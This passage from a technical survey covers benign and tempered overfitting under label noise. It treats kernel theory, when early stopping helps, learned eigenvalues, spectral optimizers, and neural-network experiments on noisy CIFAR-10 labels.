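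b_c = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The sign of a prediction is wrong with probability (1/π)·arccos(r), where r is the correlation between the prediction and g. Up to a factor that does not depend on the filter, and with zero initial values, r² equals

⟨F⟩² / ⟨F²(s + b_c)/s⟩,

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ⟨s/(s + b_c)⟩, and the two are equal only if F is proportional to s/(s + b_c). An interpolating kernel has exactly this filter when b = b_c. In terms of the kernel, that is

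μ₁/μ⋆ = c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

At this ratio, the interpolator has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. The higher-order part provides exactly the shrinkage needed for the label noise, so stopping sooner would distort the filter.

The same comparison explains when early stopping helps. Dividing the interpolator's filter by the best one gives (s + b_c)/(s + b). If μ₁/μ⋆ exceeds the critical ratio c(ε), then b is smaller than b_c and the quotient is largest at small s, so the interpolator puts too much weight on the weakest directions, where noise dominates. Training fits these directions last, so stopping early reduces their weight and lowers the error. If μ₁/μ⋆ is below c(ε), the quotient is smallest at small s. The weakest directions already have too little weight, and stopping early would reduce it further. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove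 that in this case the test error falls until the very end of training.

So the phase diagram has three regions:

- For μ₁/μ⋆ above c(ε), the best stopping time is finite.
- For μ₁/μ⋆ below c(ε), the best point is the interpolator, but other kernels do better.
- For μ₁/μ⋆ equal to c(ε), the interpolator is the best predictor in the whole family.

The boundary depends only on ε, not on the ratio n/d or the size of random initial coefficients. The threshold c(ε) is 1.03 for 10% random labels, 0.83 for 20% and 0.44 for 50%, so training to the end is best for fewer kernels as noise increases.

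For the Gaussian kernel on this sphere, a bandwidth of w = 1.41√d gives μ₁² = 1 and μ⋆² = e − 2 up to a common factor, so μ₁/μ⋆ = 1.18. Early stopping then helps when more than 4.4% of the labels are random. Narrowing the bandwidth to 1.12√d lowers the ratio to 0.83, and interpolation is then optimal with 20% random labels.

The risk formula gives the size of the differences. It treats the linear part as d components of eigenvalue μ₁²/d and the higher-order part as a ridge of μ⋆². With n/d = 1.5 and 10% random labels, the test errors at the end of training are:

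| μ₁/μ⋆ | Test error of the interpolator | Does stopping early help? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7% | yes |
| 1.5 | 24.9% | yes |
| 1.03 | 24.6% | no, best in the family |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | no |

In the curves that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for these settings, with training started from zero, the best error from early stopping is only slightly above the critical value for every kernel above the threshold. Stopping thus recovers nearly all of the two percentage points that the first kernel loses by interpolating. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, they map the loss from interpolating across sample sizes and noise levels. It is zero up to 26% random labels, and beyond that the map's contours mark losses of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Whether stopping helps at all has an exact answer, but in this model stopping often lowers the error by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

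A tuned ridge does as well as the critical kernel. Adding a ridge δ = μ₁²(b_c − b) to a kernel above the threshold turns its filter into s/(s + b_c), while the stopped flow only approximates that shape. The ridge adds to the shrinkage from μ⋆², so with a ridge already in place, stopping helps exactly when μ₁ > c(ε)·√(μ⋆² + δ). Below the threshold, the same formula for δ gives a negative ridge, as in the examples of Tsigler and Bartlett. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová consider only nonnegative ridges. Choosing the critical kernel also requires knowing ε, so it amounts to tuning the regularization through the kernel instead of the training time.

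The result assumes that the rule points in a random direction relative to the inputs. The result also holds for inputs with unequal variances if the eigenvalues stay bounded and the rule's direction is independent of the eigenvectors. A rule aligned with the top eigenvectors would need a different filter.

### Tails too short for interpolation

In that model the higher-order part acts like an infinitely long tail, so the noise it stores never affects predictions on new inputs. With a shorter tail, interpolation can be provably worse than stopping early. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies two Gaussian clouds with centres μ and −μ, a common covariance Σ, and labels that are wrong with probability f < 1/2. If p ≥ n, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin direction while its coefficients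 grow without bound.

Buna and colleagues stop training at the first iteration where the norm of the coefficients reaches four times the norm of Σ⁻¹μ, the best linear classifier. If the eigenvalues are λ_i = i^−α with α > 1, the share of wrong predictions beyond the unavoidable minimum then falls like n^(−α/(α+1)), the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, it falls like ln n/n.

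For comparison, take any linear classifier that gets every training label right, by whatever algorithm. If the overlap between the clouds stays fixed, p is a sufficiently large multiple of n, and n is large enough, its excess error is with high probability at least a constant times (1 − 2f)·n/p. When p grows like n·ln n, the bound is of order 1/ln n:

| n | Order of the stopped error, α = 2 | Order of the bound for interpolators |
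|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

The entries leave out unknown constants, so only the change from row to row is meaningful. Halving the interpolator's bound requires squaring the sample size. This slow improvement can occur without wrong labels, since the clouds overlap and some points lie on the wrong side anyway.

The bound weakens as p grows. With p = n² it is only of order 1/n, so it no longer separates the two methods. This fits the theory of harmless tails. In simulations with 972 samples, 3,888 components and 10% flipped labels, the excess error fell and then rose during training for both kinds of eigenvalue decay.

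The stopping rule uses the norm of the best classifier, which nobody knows in advance. Buna and colleagues present the rule as proof that a good stopping time exists. In practice, one would have to choose the time with held-out data, which leaves fewer samples for training.

### Fitting almost all of the noise

Between the best stopping time and full interpolation lie models whose training error is positive but below σ². These have fitted part of the noise. Their test error follows from the risk formula and a companion formula for the training error, which Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, also use:

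training error ≈ (δ/(nκ))² · test error.

Write ω for ΣL_i/n. The learnabilities and δ/κ add up to n, so δ/(nκ) = 1 − ω, and ω rises from 0 to 1 as the ridge shrinks to zero. For λ_i = i^−α with many more components than samples, ΣL_i² is (1 − 1/α)·ΣL_i, as in the derivation of the limit ασ². When n is large enough for the missed signal to be negligible, this gives

test error = σ²/(1 − (1 − 1/α)ω),

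training error = (1 − ω)² · test error.

Eliminating ω gives the test error for each level of training error, in units of σ²:

| Training error | α = 1.1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.71 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

When the eigenvalues decay slowly, fitting the noise raises the test error by at most 10% at any level. When they decay fast, the last steps raise it the most. For α = 4, removing the final 0.05σ² of training error raises the test error by more than σ².

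In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) prove the exact trade-off for Gaussian features and any fixed ratio of components to samples. Their simulated ridge regressions fall close to the predicted curves. As in the table, fitting further below the noise level does more harm when α is larger.

They also prove that the squared norm of such a ridge fit grows at least like n^α if its training error stays at a fixed level below σ². This undermines explanations like that of Koehler and colleagues. A bound of the form B²T_k/n, where B is the norm and k is fixed, grows like n^(α−1), although the test error in the table never exceeds ασ². Wang and colleagues find that even the sharper version of the bound tends to infinity. The norm therefore can't explain why overfitting stays tempered for power laws.

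### How much noise is worth fitting

In the last table, fitting less is always better because the missed signal is negligible. At realistic sample sizes, the missed signal is often not negligible, and learning more of it can require fitting the noise. Simon and colleagues study eigenvalues λ_i = i^−α with a target whose signal variance in component i is i^−β.

Let M be the signal variance that the interpolator misses. If 1 < β < 2α + 1 and n is large, a fit with a given ω misses M·ω^(−(β−1)), so

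test error = (M·ω^(−(β−1)) + σ²) / (1 − (1 − 1/α)ω).

A larger ω lowers the numerator, which holds the missed signal and the noise, and also lowers the denominator, which measures how much random error the fit adds. Differentiating at ω = 1 shows when the numerator wins all the way to the end. Interpolation is the best choice among ridges of zero or more exactly when

σ² ≤ M(β − α)/(α − 1).

The target's tail must be heavy enough that the missed signal M is comparable to the noise, but the signal must still fall off faster than the eigenvalues (β > α). Otherwise, the signal in the tail is too strong for the model's shrinkage and acts as further noise. Slow eigenvalue decay helps, because when α is close to 1, interpolation adds little test error and the right-hand side is large.

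With α = 1.2 and β = 1.6, the condition is σ² ≤ 2M. If σ² is half of M, a ridge that leaves the training error at a quarter of the test error raises the test error by 22% compared with interpolation. Simon and colleagues call this obligatory overfitting. A model here loses a fixed share of its accuracy by not interpolating, unlike in benign overfitting. If σ² is 10M, the best fit has a training error of 0.29 times its test error, and interpolating raises the test error by 5% compared with that fit.

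For fixed σ², M shrinks as n grows, so the condition eventually fails and some regularization becomes better again. Obligatory overfitting occurs in tasks with little label noise or too few samples to learn most of the target. Simon and colleagues report it for convolutional tangent kernels on standard image datasets. In their experiments, the eigenvalues and targets followed power laws closely enough to predict the test error at each level of fitting, and test error was lowest when training error was near zero.

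## Training that changes the eigenvalues

In every model so far, the eigenvalues stay fixed during training. Gradient descent then fits component i at a rate proportional to λ_i, so it learns the components in the same order whatever the target is. If the signal is in a component with a small eigenvalue, training long enough to fit it also fits the noise in every component with a larger eigenvalue.

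In the earlier sequence-model example with λ_i = i^−2, σ = 1, 1,000 samples and a signal of variance 1 in component 1, gradient flow with early stopping had an excess risk of 0.0018. If the signal is in component 100 instead, the excess risk at the best stopping time is 0.165, about ninety times as high. At that point, gradient flow has learned 98% of the signal variance but has also fitted as much noise as it would by fully fitting 146 components.

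This mismatch arises when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. Li and Lin consider a function of d coordinates that depends on only d₀ of them and has m derivatives. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives an error of order n^(−2m/(2m+d)), while one restricted to the relevant coordinates gives n^(−2m/(2m+d₀)). With m = 2, d = 10 and d₀ = 2, a thousand times more data reduces the error by a factor of about 7 with the first kernel and 100 with the second. But choosing the second kernel requires knowing which coordinates the function depends on.

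### Coefficients as products

Li and Lin let gradient descent learn the eigenvalues along with the coefficients. In the sequence model, where z_i is the noisy estimate of the true coefficient θ_i, they write each fitted coefficient as a product of two trainable numbers, θ̂_i = a_iβ_i, with a_i starting at √λ_i and β_i at zero. The kernel's current eigenvalue for component i is a_i². Holding a_i fixed gives ordinary kernel gradient descent.

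For a single component, dropping the index, gradient flow on both factors gives

da/dt = β(z − θ̂), dβ/dt = a(z − θ̂).

Both a² and β² grow at the rate 2θ̂(z − θ̂), so their difference a² − β² keeps its initial value λ. Combining this with θ̂ = aβ gives

dθ̂/dt = (a² + β²)(z − θ̂) = √(λ² + 4θ̂²) · (z − θ̂).

The factor in front starts at λ and grows with the fitted coefficient, whereas it would stay at λ if the eigenvalue were fixed. If λ is much smaller than |z|, the coefficient reaches half of z after a time of about ln(4|z|/λ)/(2|z|), compared with (ln 2)/λ for a fixed eigenvalue. The time with a changing eigenvalue depends only logarithmically on the initial eigenvalue.

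In the example, component 100 has λ = 0.0001 and z close to 1. Its eigenvalue rises from 0.0001 to about 1 during training, so it reaches half its final value at t = 5.3 instead of t = 6,900. A component with the same initial eigenvalue that contains only noise typically has z of about 0.03, and gradient flow has fitted less than 1% of that noise by t = 32 (√n). Stopping there gives an excess risk of about 0.01 instead of 0.165.

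Li and Lin also add D extra layers by writing θ̂ = a·b^D·β, where b starts at the same small value b₀ in every component. The equations become

da/dt = b^D β(z − θ̂),

db/dt = D·a·b^(D−1) β(z − θ̂),

dβ/dt = a·b^D(z − θ̂).

The eigenvalue is now a²b^(2D), and two quantities stay constant: a² − β² = λ and b² − Dβ² = b₀².

### Signal and noise components

Li and Lin stop training at a time of order n^((D+1)/(D+2)), which is √n without extra layers, and choose b₀ of order n^(−1/(2(D+2))). A coefficient of size 1/√n, the noise level, needs about this long to grow. What happens to a component depends on its signal and its initial eigenvalue:

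- **Strong signal.** If |θ_k| is at least a constant times ln n/√n, the eigenvalue rises to at least a constant times |θ_k|^((2D+2)/(D+2)). Without extra layers, that is a constant times |θ_k|.
- **Noise with a small initial eigenvalue.** If |θ_k| is at most 1/√n and λ_k is below about n^(−1/(D+2)), the factor a·b^D grows by at most a constant times exp(C(√ln n + √ln k)). This limit increases with n, but more slowly than any power of n. The fitted noise stays negligible.
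- **Noise with a large initial eigenvalue.** Training fits this noise as a fixed kernel would. The initial speed is λ_k·b₀^(2D), and multiplying it by the stopping time gives λ_k·n^(1/(D+2)). Components with λ_k above n^(−1/(D+2)) therefore have time to fit their noise.

For λ_i = i^−α, the third group has about n^(1/((D+2)α)) components, and each adds about σ²/n to the excess risk. The table gives the number of components in this group for a million samples, ignoring constants.

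| Extra layers D | α = 1.1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 534 | 32 |
| 1 | 66 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |

Depth helps because the small factor b₀ slows every component at the start. Strong signals still escape within the training time, but fewer noise components do.

### The error rate

The theorem combines these cases. Let Φ be the number of components with |θ_i| ≥ √(ln n/n), and let Ψ be the total signal variance of those with |θ_i| < ln n/√n. For any s > 0 and large enough n, with probability at least 1 − C′/n²,

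excess risk ≤ C · { [Φ·ln n + n^((1+s)/((D+2)α))]/n + Ψ }.

The first term is the error from estimating the strong components, the second is from fitting noise in components with large initial eigenvalues, and the third is from weak signal that the model may miss. Up to logarithmic factors, someone who knew which components were strong would also have the first and third errors.

The proof assumes bounded eigenfunctions, such as sines and cosines, and eigenvalues that follow a power law with α > 1. The absolute values of the coefficients must have a finite sum, and the positions of the strong components can grow at most polynomially with n.

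In the scattered targets considered earlier, the i-th largest coefficient has squared size i^(−2r−1) and sits at position i^q. For these targets, learned eigenvalues give a rate of n^(−2r/(2r+1)) instead of n^(−2r/(2r+q)), up to logarithms, if α > (2r + 1)/(D + 2). For r = 1, this requires α above 1.5 without extra layers (D = 0), and one extra layer (D = 1) is enough for every α above 1.

Learning the eigenvalues also makes the stopping time easier to choose, because the choice requires only n and D. With fixed eigenvalues, the best time is of order n^(qα/(2r+q)), which depends on the unknown r and q.

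In one simulation, Li and Lin fitted 400 noisy samples of a wave that varied along only one of two input coordinates. The wave's main frequencies were 7 and 8, and about 150 two-dimensional waves have a total frequency of 7 or less. The fixed kernel fitted noise in many of these unrelated waves, while the model with learned eigenvalues concentrated on the true direction and had a lower test error. The learned model also outperformed the fixed kernel in further simulations with two to four coordinates, and extra layers helped.

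These guarantees apply to a model whose training stops before it fits most of the noise, so they do not show that interpolation is harmless. In the sequence model, continued training moves every θ̂_i to z_i, which includes the noise. The sequence model also keeps the eigenfunctions fixed, whereas training an ordinary neural network can change both its eigenvalues and its eigenfunctions.

### Flipping labels at random during training

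In some neural networks, too, a feature grows faster the larger it already is. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study a two-layer network whose units square their positive inputs. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed vector μ multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the other a random d-dimensional vector with variance ν² per coordinate. The labels are all correct, but the network can fit them by memorizing the random vectors instead of learning μ.

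All n examples push the network toward μ, so its response to μ grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖². Only one example pushes it toward a given random vector, so that response grows at a rate proportional to ν²d/n. When n‖μ‖²/(ν²d) is much smaller than 1, the network memorizes the examples first, and the training loss and gradient become small before it has learned μ. In this regime, gradient descent can reach arbitrarily small training loss, but its test error is at least 24%.

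Label-noise gradient descent flips each training label at random with a small probability at every step. When an example that the network has memorized appears with the wrong label, the gradient pushes strongly against the memorized output. With a flip probability of 10%, the average gradient on an example's output is zero once the output reaches ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so the loss cannot reach zero. The flips keep the memorized noise at a constant level while the response to μ continues to grow.

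At a suitable training time, the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, so it is small when d is much larger than n². The training loss is still of constant order at that point. Training takes longer than gradient descent needs to fit the training data, by a factor of about ν²d/(n‖μ‖²).

In an experiment with a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10, label-noise gradient descent had higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent at every level of noise added to the fine detail of the images, and the gap widened as the noise increased. Both the theorem and the experiment concern noise in the inputs, so neither shows that random label flips protect a network against labels that are wrong throughout training.

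### Equal steps in every direction

An optimizer can also change which directions a model learns first. Muon, an optimizer for large neural networks, approximately sets every nonzero singular value of each gradient matrix to 1 while keeping the singular vectors the same. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies an exact version that uses the whole training set at each step. This version takes steps of equal size in strong and weak directions.

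In their model, each input is a signal matrix multiplied by the true label, plus a random rank-one matrix called a shortcut. Each shortcut belongs to a single example, so it doesn't help classify new data, but a linear classifier can use it to memorize that example's label. Some training labels are wrong, and both gradient descent and spectral gradient descent eventually fit all of them.

The result depends on whether the shortcuts all share one singular direction (collapsed) or each have their own (dispersed). The table gives approximate test errors, calculated from the classifiers that the two methods converge to. The calculation uses 100 samples, 20% wrong labels, a rank-one signal of strength 1, and shortcuts of strength 125 in 100,000 dimensions.

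| Shortcuts | Gradient descent | Spectral, one step | Spectral, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 45% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Dispersed | about 0 | about 0 | 11% |

Collapsed shortcuts combine into one direction much stronger than the signal. Equal steps limit that direction to the same size as the signal, while gradient descent lets it dominate. Dispersed shortcuts fill 100 separate directions, and long training with equal steps makes each one much larger than the signal direction.

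Braun and colleagues simulated the same settings with 45% wrong labels. Gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both fitted every training label after one step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral gradient descent was nearly perfect on test data and gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent was much better than spectral gradient descent.

A single spectral step fits every label and predicts well for either arrangement, but with dispersed shortcuts, further training makes the classifier worse. After one step, the signal direction and each shortcut direction have the same size. Increasing the signal coefficient helps the correctly labelled examples and hurts the wrongly labelled ones, which gain weight in the loss until the two groups' gradients along the signal direction nearly cancel. The shortcut directions keep growing, and the signal's size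 relative to each of them falls from 1 to about 0.015.

If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, the signal's share tends to zero, and the test error in the simulation was close to chance. Small random correlations between the shortcuts preserve a little of the signal. The ratio of this signal to the noise from a new shortcut grows like √n, so the error still falls exponentially with the sample size.

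All of these classifiers interpolate the same labels, so they differ only because of the optimizer and the training time. The theory covers linear classifiers trained on the full dataset, and Braun and colleagues leave nonlinear models and practical versions of Muon to future work.

### Noise in directions that training does not move

The theories above each cover a particular model. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) propose an explanation that covers any differentiable network, including one whose kernel changes substantially during training. They argue that label noise ends up in a "reservoir" of output directions that no test prediction depends on, and that this explains benign overfitting, among other phenomena.

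Let e(t) be the list of n training errors at time t. Under squared loss, gradient flow gives

de/dt = −J(t)J(t)ᵀe/n,

where J(t) contains the gradients of the training outputs with respect to the weights. Along any given run this equation is linear, so e(T) = M·e(0) for some matrix M. For an initial error h, training removes a loss of (‖h‖² − ‖Mh‖²)/(2n). The reservoir consists of the directions h for which this is zero, and the signal channel is everything perpendicular to them.

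If training removes no loss from h, then J(t)ᵀ maps the error that starts as h to zero throughout training, so h never changes the weights. Training labels can influence test predictions only through the weights, so an error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction, even if the kernel changes during training.

But if h doesn't change the weights, it doesn't change the training predictions either. The same equations give Mh = h, so all the noise in the reservoir remains in the training error, and the model has not memorized it.

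In ordinary regression with 10 components and 100 samples, for example, the reservoir has 90 dimensions and holds 90% of the noise variance. The other 10% lies in the signal channel and gives an excess risk of about 0.1σ². The noise in the reservoir is harmless here because the 10 coefficients cannot fit it.

If training reaches exact interpolation, the reservoir contains no part of the initial error. The initial error e(0) has a signal-channel part e_s and a reservoir part e_r. Training removes nothing from e_r, so it can reduce the loss by at most ‖e_s‖²/(2n). The initial loss is (‖e_s‖² + ‖e_r‖²)/(2n), so training can reach zero loss only if e_r = 0. All the label noise is then in the signal channel, unless signal and noise exactly cancel in the reservoir.

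The earlier tail of 10,000 components with eigenvalue 0.001 shows that noise can be almost harmless even when the reservoir is empty. With 100 samples, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are all about 8 or more, so training fits all of the noise.

For a fixed kernel, Litman and Guo's formula for the error from noise at interpolation, averaged over test inputs, reduces to σ²·trace(Σ(XᵀX)⁺), the variance term of the minimum-norm interpolator. They present the formula as their result on benign overfitting, but it shows only that the variance is finite. Showing that the variance is small still requires the effective-rank conditions. One of their captions describes a model with zero training loss as having leftover noise in the reservoir, but zero training loss leaves no such noise.

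Litman and Guo also prove that, under squared loss, a fixed linear map turns the total change in the training predictions into the total change in the test predictions. In their experiment, the kernel's change peaked at 4.8 times its initial size, and the predicted changes still had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones. However, when the reservoir is empty, the matrix that describes the training changes is invertible, so such a map exists for any test predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't restrict how well an interpolating model generalizes.

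The remaining argument concerns noise inside the signal channel. When stochastic gradient descent uses small random batches, the random part of its updates accumulates as the square root of training time, while the signal accumulates in proportion to training time. The systematic push along a noise direction also grows in proportion to time, but it is smaller than the signal by a factor of √n.

This last estimate assumes that replacing two training examples changes the gradient at either of them by only about 1/n. Memorization generally violates this assumption, because the error at a memorized example is zero but would be about as large as the label noise if the model had trained without it. The argument can therefore describe training before the model memorizes the noise, but not the interpolating model at the end.

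Litman and Guo derive a training rule from the theory. For a batch of b examples, the rule updates a weight only if the squared mean of its gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1. The cutoff is about one standard error, so a weight whose gradient is pure Gaussian noise would still pass on about 32% of batches.

In a modular division task, a transformer trained with a version of this rule reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 with AdamW, a standard optimizer. In another experiment, a small language model was fine-tuned on pairs of responses ranked by preference, with 30% of the rankings reversed. The rule raised the model's accuracy on correctly ranked pairs from 56.6% to 64.1%.

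## Evidence from neural networks and diffusion models

The theorems so far apply to linear models, kernels and simplified networks. Ordinary networks learn their own features, so only experiments can show how fitted label noise affects them. In 2022, experiments by Mallinar and colleagues on several kinds of network and dataset suggested that networks trained until they fit noisy labels are tempered, and that networks stopped early are nearly benign.

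### Error floors in image networks

They flipped a share f of the training labels, trained a network, and measured its error on correctly labelled test data, then repeated this with larger and larger training sets. If overfitting is benign, the test error falls to its noise-free level for every f below one half, while if it is tempered, the error levels off at a value that increases with f.

The main experiment used a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image network, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles) with up to 50% of the labels flipped. Test error rose with the fraction of flipped labels. Larger training sets did not remove the effect, and the error curves converged to a limit above zero. The same happened on the ten-class version with up to 90% wrong labels. A VGG-19 network on CINIC-10, a larger dataset of similar images, gave a similar result in a single run.

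The limiting curves were close to straight lines with slope one, so each extra percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest training point, gives the same line. Kernel regression is usually less sensitive to label noise, with an excess risk well below σ² for common kernels in high dimension. Mallinar and colleagues did not explain the difference.

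Another experiment used a deliberately easy task. The inputs were points on a nine-dimensional sphere, the true label was always +1, and a share of the training labels was flipped to −1. A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units still mislabelled some new points after interpolating as many as 360,000 examples.

With early stopping at an epoch chosen by cross-validation, Wide ResNets trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in SVHN, a set of house-number images, had test error that approached zero as n grew, even with many flipped labels. The error of the interpolating networks quickly converged to a line that rose with the fraction of flipped labels. Fully connected networks classifying MNIST digits as odd or even showed the same difference between one epoch of training and full training.

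In a regression experiment, the target was the constant 1 and the labels had Gaussian noise of variance 1. Early in training, the test error came close to its minimum of 1 for every sample size. Once the training error fell below 1, the network had begun to fit noise, and its test error rose for the rest of training to a level that hardly depended on sample size.

These floors are extrapolated from moderately sized datasets. Mallinar and colleagues left open whether some tasks lead interpolating networks to benign or catastrophic overfitting.

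### Networks that are best at the end of training

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found large networks that fitted every random label with almost no increase in test error. Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked the error on 2,000 new cat and dog images, and the share of automobiles whose random label the network had not yet fitted.

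They compared six kinds of model:

- a convolutional network with random, fixed features, in which only the output layer was trained;
- convolutional networks with two, four and six layers;
- two residual networks, ResNet-16 and the deeper WRN-28.

Each had versions with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The fully trained networks ran for 1,500 epochs on squared loss, without weight decay or image augmentation. Each curve is based on about 30 runs.

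The fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks got worse late in training, as the older results suggest. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and stopping them earlier did not visibly help.

Classifying every training example according to its random label is a weaker condition than interpolation. The network's output only has to match the sign of the label, while interpolation requires it to equal exactly +1 or −1. The squared training loss was still positive and slowly falling after 1,500 epochs. The experiment therefore shows that large networks can classify every noisy example as labeled without harm, but it doesn't reach the exact fit that the kernel theory describes.

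Putting the noise on automobiles could also make it easier to contain, since a network can fit a separate class arbitrarily without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this by replacing the automobiles with more cats and dogs, randomly labeled. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their test error later rose less than that of the fixed-feature and two-layer models, although some deep architectures still had a visible gap.

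A more common training recipe produced the same pattern. With cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a decaying learning rate, the test error of five architectures of about 2.7 million parameters each levelled off after they had fit every random label. Experiments on one residual network also varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images, the batch size from 128 to 1,024, and the share of random labels up to 80%. The final test error differed substantially across these settings but stayed close to the lowest value recorded during each run.

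Kernels trained on the same kind of images can differ in whether fitting label noise raises test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained Gaussian kernels of several bandwidths on 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. Some kernels had a clear best stopping time, while for others interpolating the training data raised test error little or not at all. The final errors differed widely, and a kernel that gained nothing from early stopping was not necessarily the most accurate.

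### Growing samples and fixed samples

Mallinar and colleagues examine how far the fully trained network's error stays above the best possible error as n grows, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examine whether the same network, on the same data, performed better earlier in training. So a network can perform best at the end of training and still be far from the best possible predictor.

For example, the critical kernel in their phase diagram performs best when it interpolates, but it still misclassifies 24.6% of new inputs in the case tabulated earlier.

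By the same formula, the error also falls, from that 24.6% at 1.5 samples per input coordinate to about 2.5% at 150. The formula assumes that the number of coordinates grows with n. If that number stays fixed, kernels with power-law eigenvalues keep a constant excess risk, so the same model can memorize harmlessly at moderate n and have an error floor at very large n.

This does not resolve every disagreement. The Wide ResNets on SVHN and the ResNet18 of Wen and colleagues did better when stopped early, but deep networks of this kind gained nothing from early stopping in the newer experiments.

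Task difficulty and sample size may explain the difference. Telling the digit 0 from the digit 1 is easy, so a network learns the signal within a few epochs and further training adds mostly noise. Telling cats from dogs with 5,600 correctly labelled images is hard, and a network may still be learning useful features while it fits the random labels. In fixed kernels, the obligatory overfitting that Simon and colleagues described ends once the training set is large enough. If the same holds for networks, the large networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained should begin to benefit from early stopping on much larger training sets, though the two researchers saw no sign of this with up to 9,216 images.

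Theory does not settle whether memorized label noise is harmless in networks that learn features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite two analyses that follow the training of shallow networks to interpolation, and both conclude that fitting the noise eventually raises test error. Their own theory shows that interpolation can be optimal, but it keeps the kernel fixed, so it does not show how training would lead a network to the right kernel.

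### A second fall in test loss

A rise in test loss during training may be temporary. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks, with seven, five and three layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 30% of the labels changed to a wrong class. They trained the largest network for 100,000 epochs and the others for a million.

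For about 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After epoch 7,000 the test loss fell again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. The five-layer network's test loss neither rose nor fell a second time, and the three-layer network's rose and did not recover. By the end of training, all three fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, so how well they fitted the labels does not explain why only the seven-layer network's test loss fell a second time.

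Kubo and colleagues then compared how the networks represent correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. For each hidden layer, they averaged the activations within each group and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. In the seven- and five-layer networks, the similarity began to drop when the networks started to fit the wrong labels quickly, and it dropped most in the layers near the output. New images that the network classified correctly had activations similar to those of the correctly labelled group, while the activations of misclassified images were closer to those of the wrongly labelled group.

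The two groups also separated in the five-layer network, which had no second descent, so separation alone can't be the cause of the descent. In the seven-layer network, the activation of one unit in the second layer grew to more than ten times that typical of the others at about the time the test loss began to fall. The smaller networks developed such units too, but only shortly before the end of their million epochs. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit compresses the common pattern into a small part of the network and leaves the rest free to memorize, but the experiment shows only that the unit's growth coincided with the fall in test loss.

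They call the final state benign overfitting, in a looser sense than the definition used for kernels. The test loss improves after the model has fitted the noise, but they did not test whether it approaches the best possible value as n grows. They also measured activations rather than eigenvalues, so the result does not show whether the noise ended up in directions with small variance.

### Noise in the low-variance directions of pretrained features

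When a network's features are fixed, one can vary their spectrum directly. A linear probe freezes a network already trained on other data and trains only a linear classifier on its last-layer outputs. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 images through each of three networks pretrained on ImageNet. They changed up to 40% of the labels to a wrong class and trained the probe on only the first k principal components of the features, which are the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix in decreasing order of variance.

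In all three networks, the first 40 components held almost all of the signal, with at least 98.5% of the variation between class averages. The first 60 held only 59% to 73% of the total variance of the features, so the later components varied a good deal but carried little information about the class.

The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Features | All components, no noise | All components, 40% noise | Best k, 40% noise | All components, tuned penalty, 40% noise |
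|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% (k ≈ 40) | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% (k ≈ 60) | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% (k ≈ 60) | 85.9% |

With correct labels, using all or nearly all components worked best. With noisy labels, discarding about 90% or more of them recovered most of the lost accuracy. At 40% noise, random projections to k dimensions, which mix large and small components, recovered half to three quarters as much. Part of the gain therefore comes from fitting fewer coefficients, and the rest from keeping the large components.

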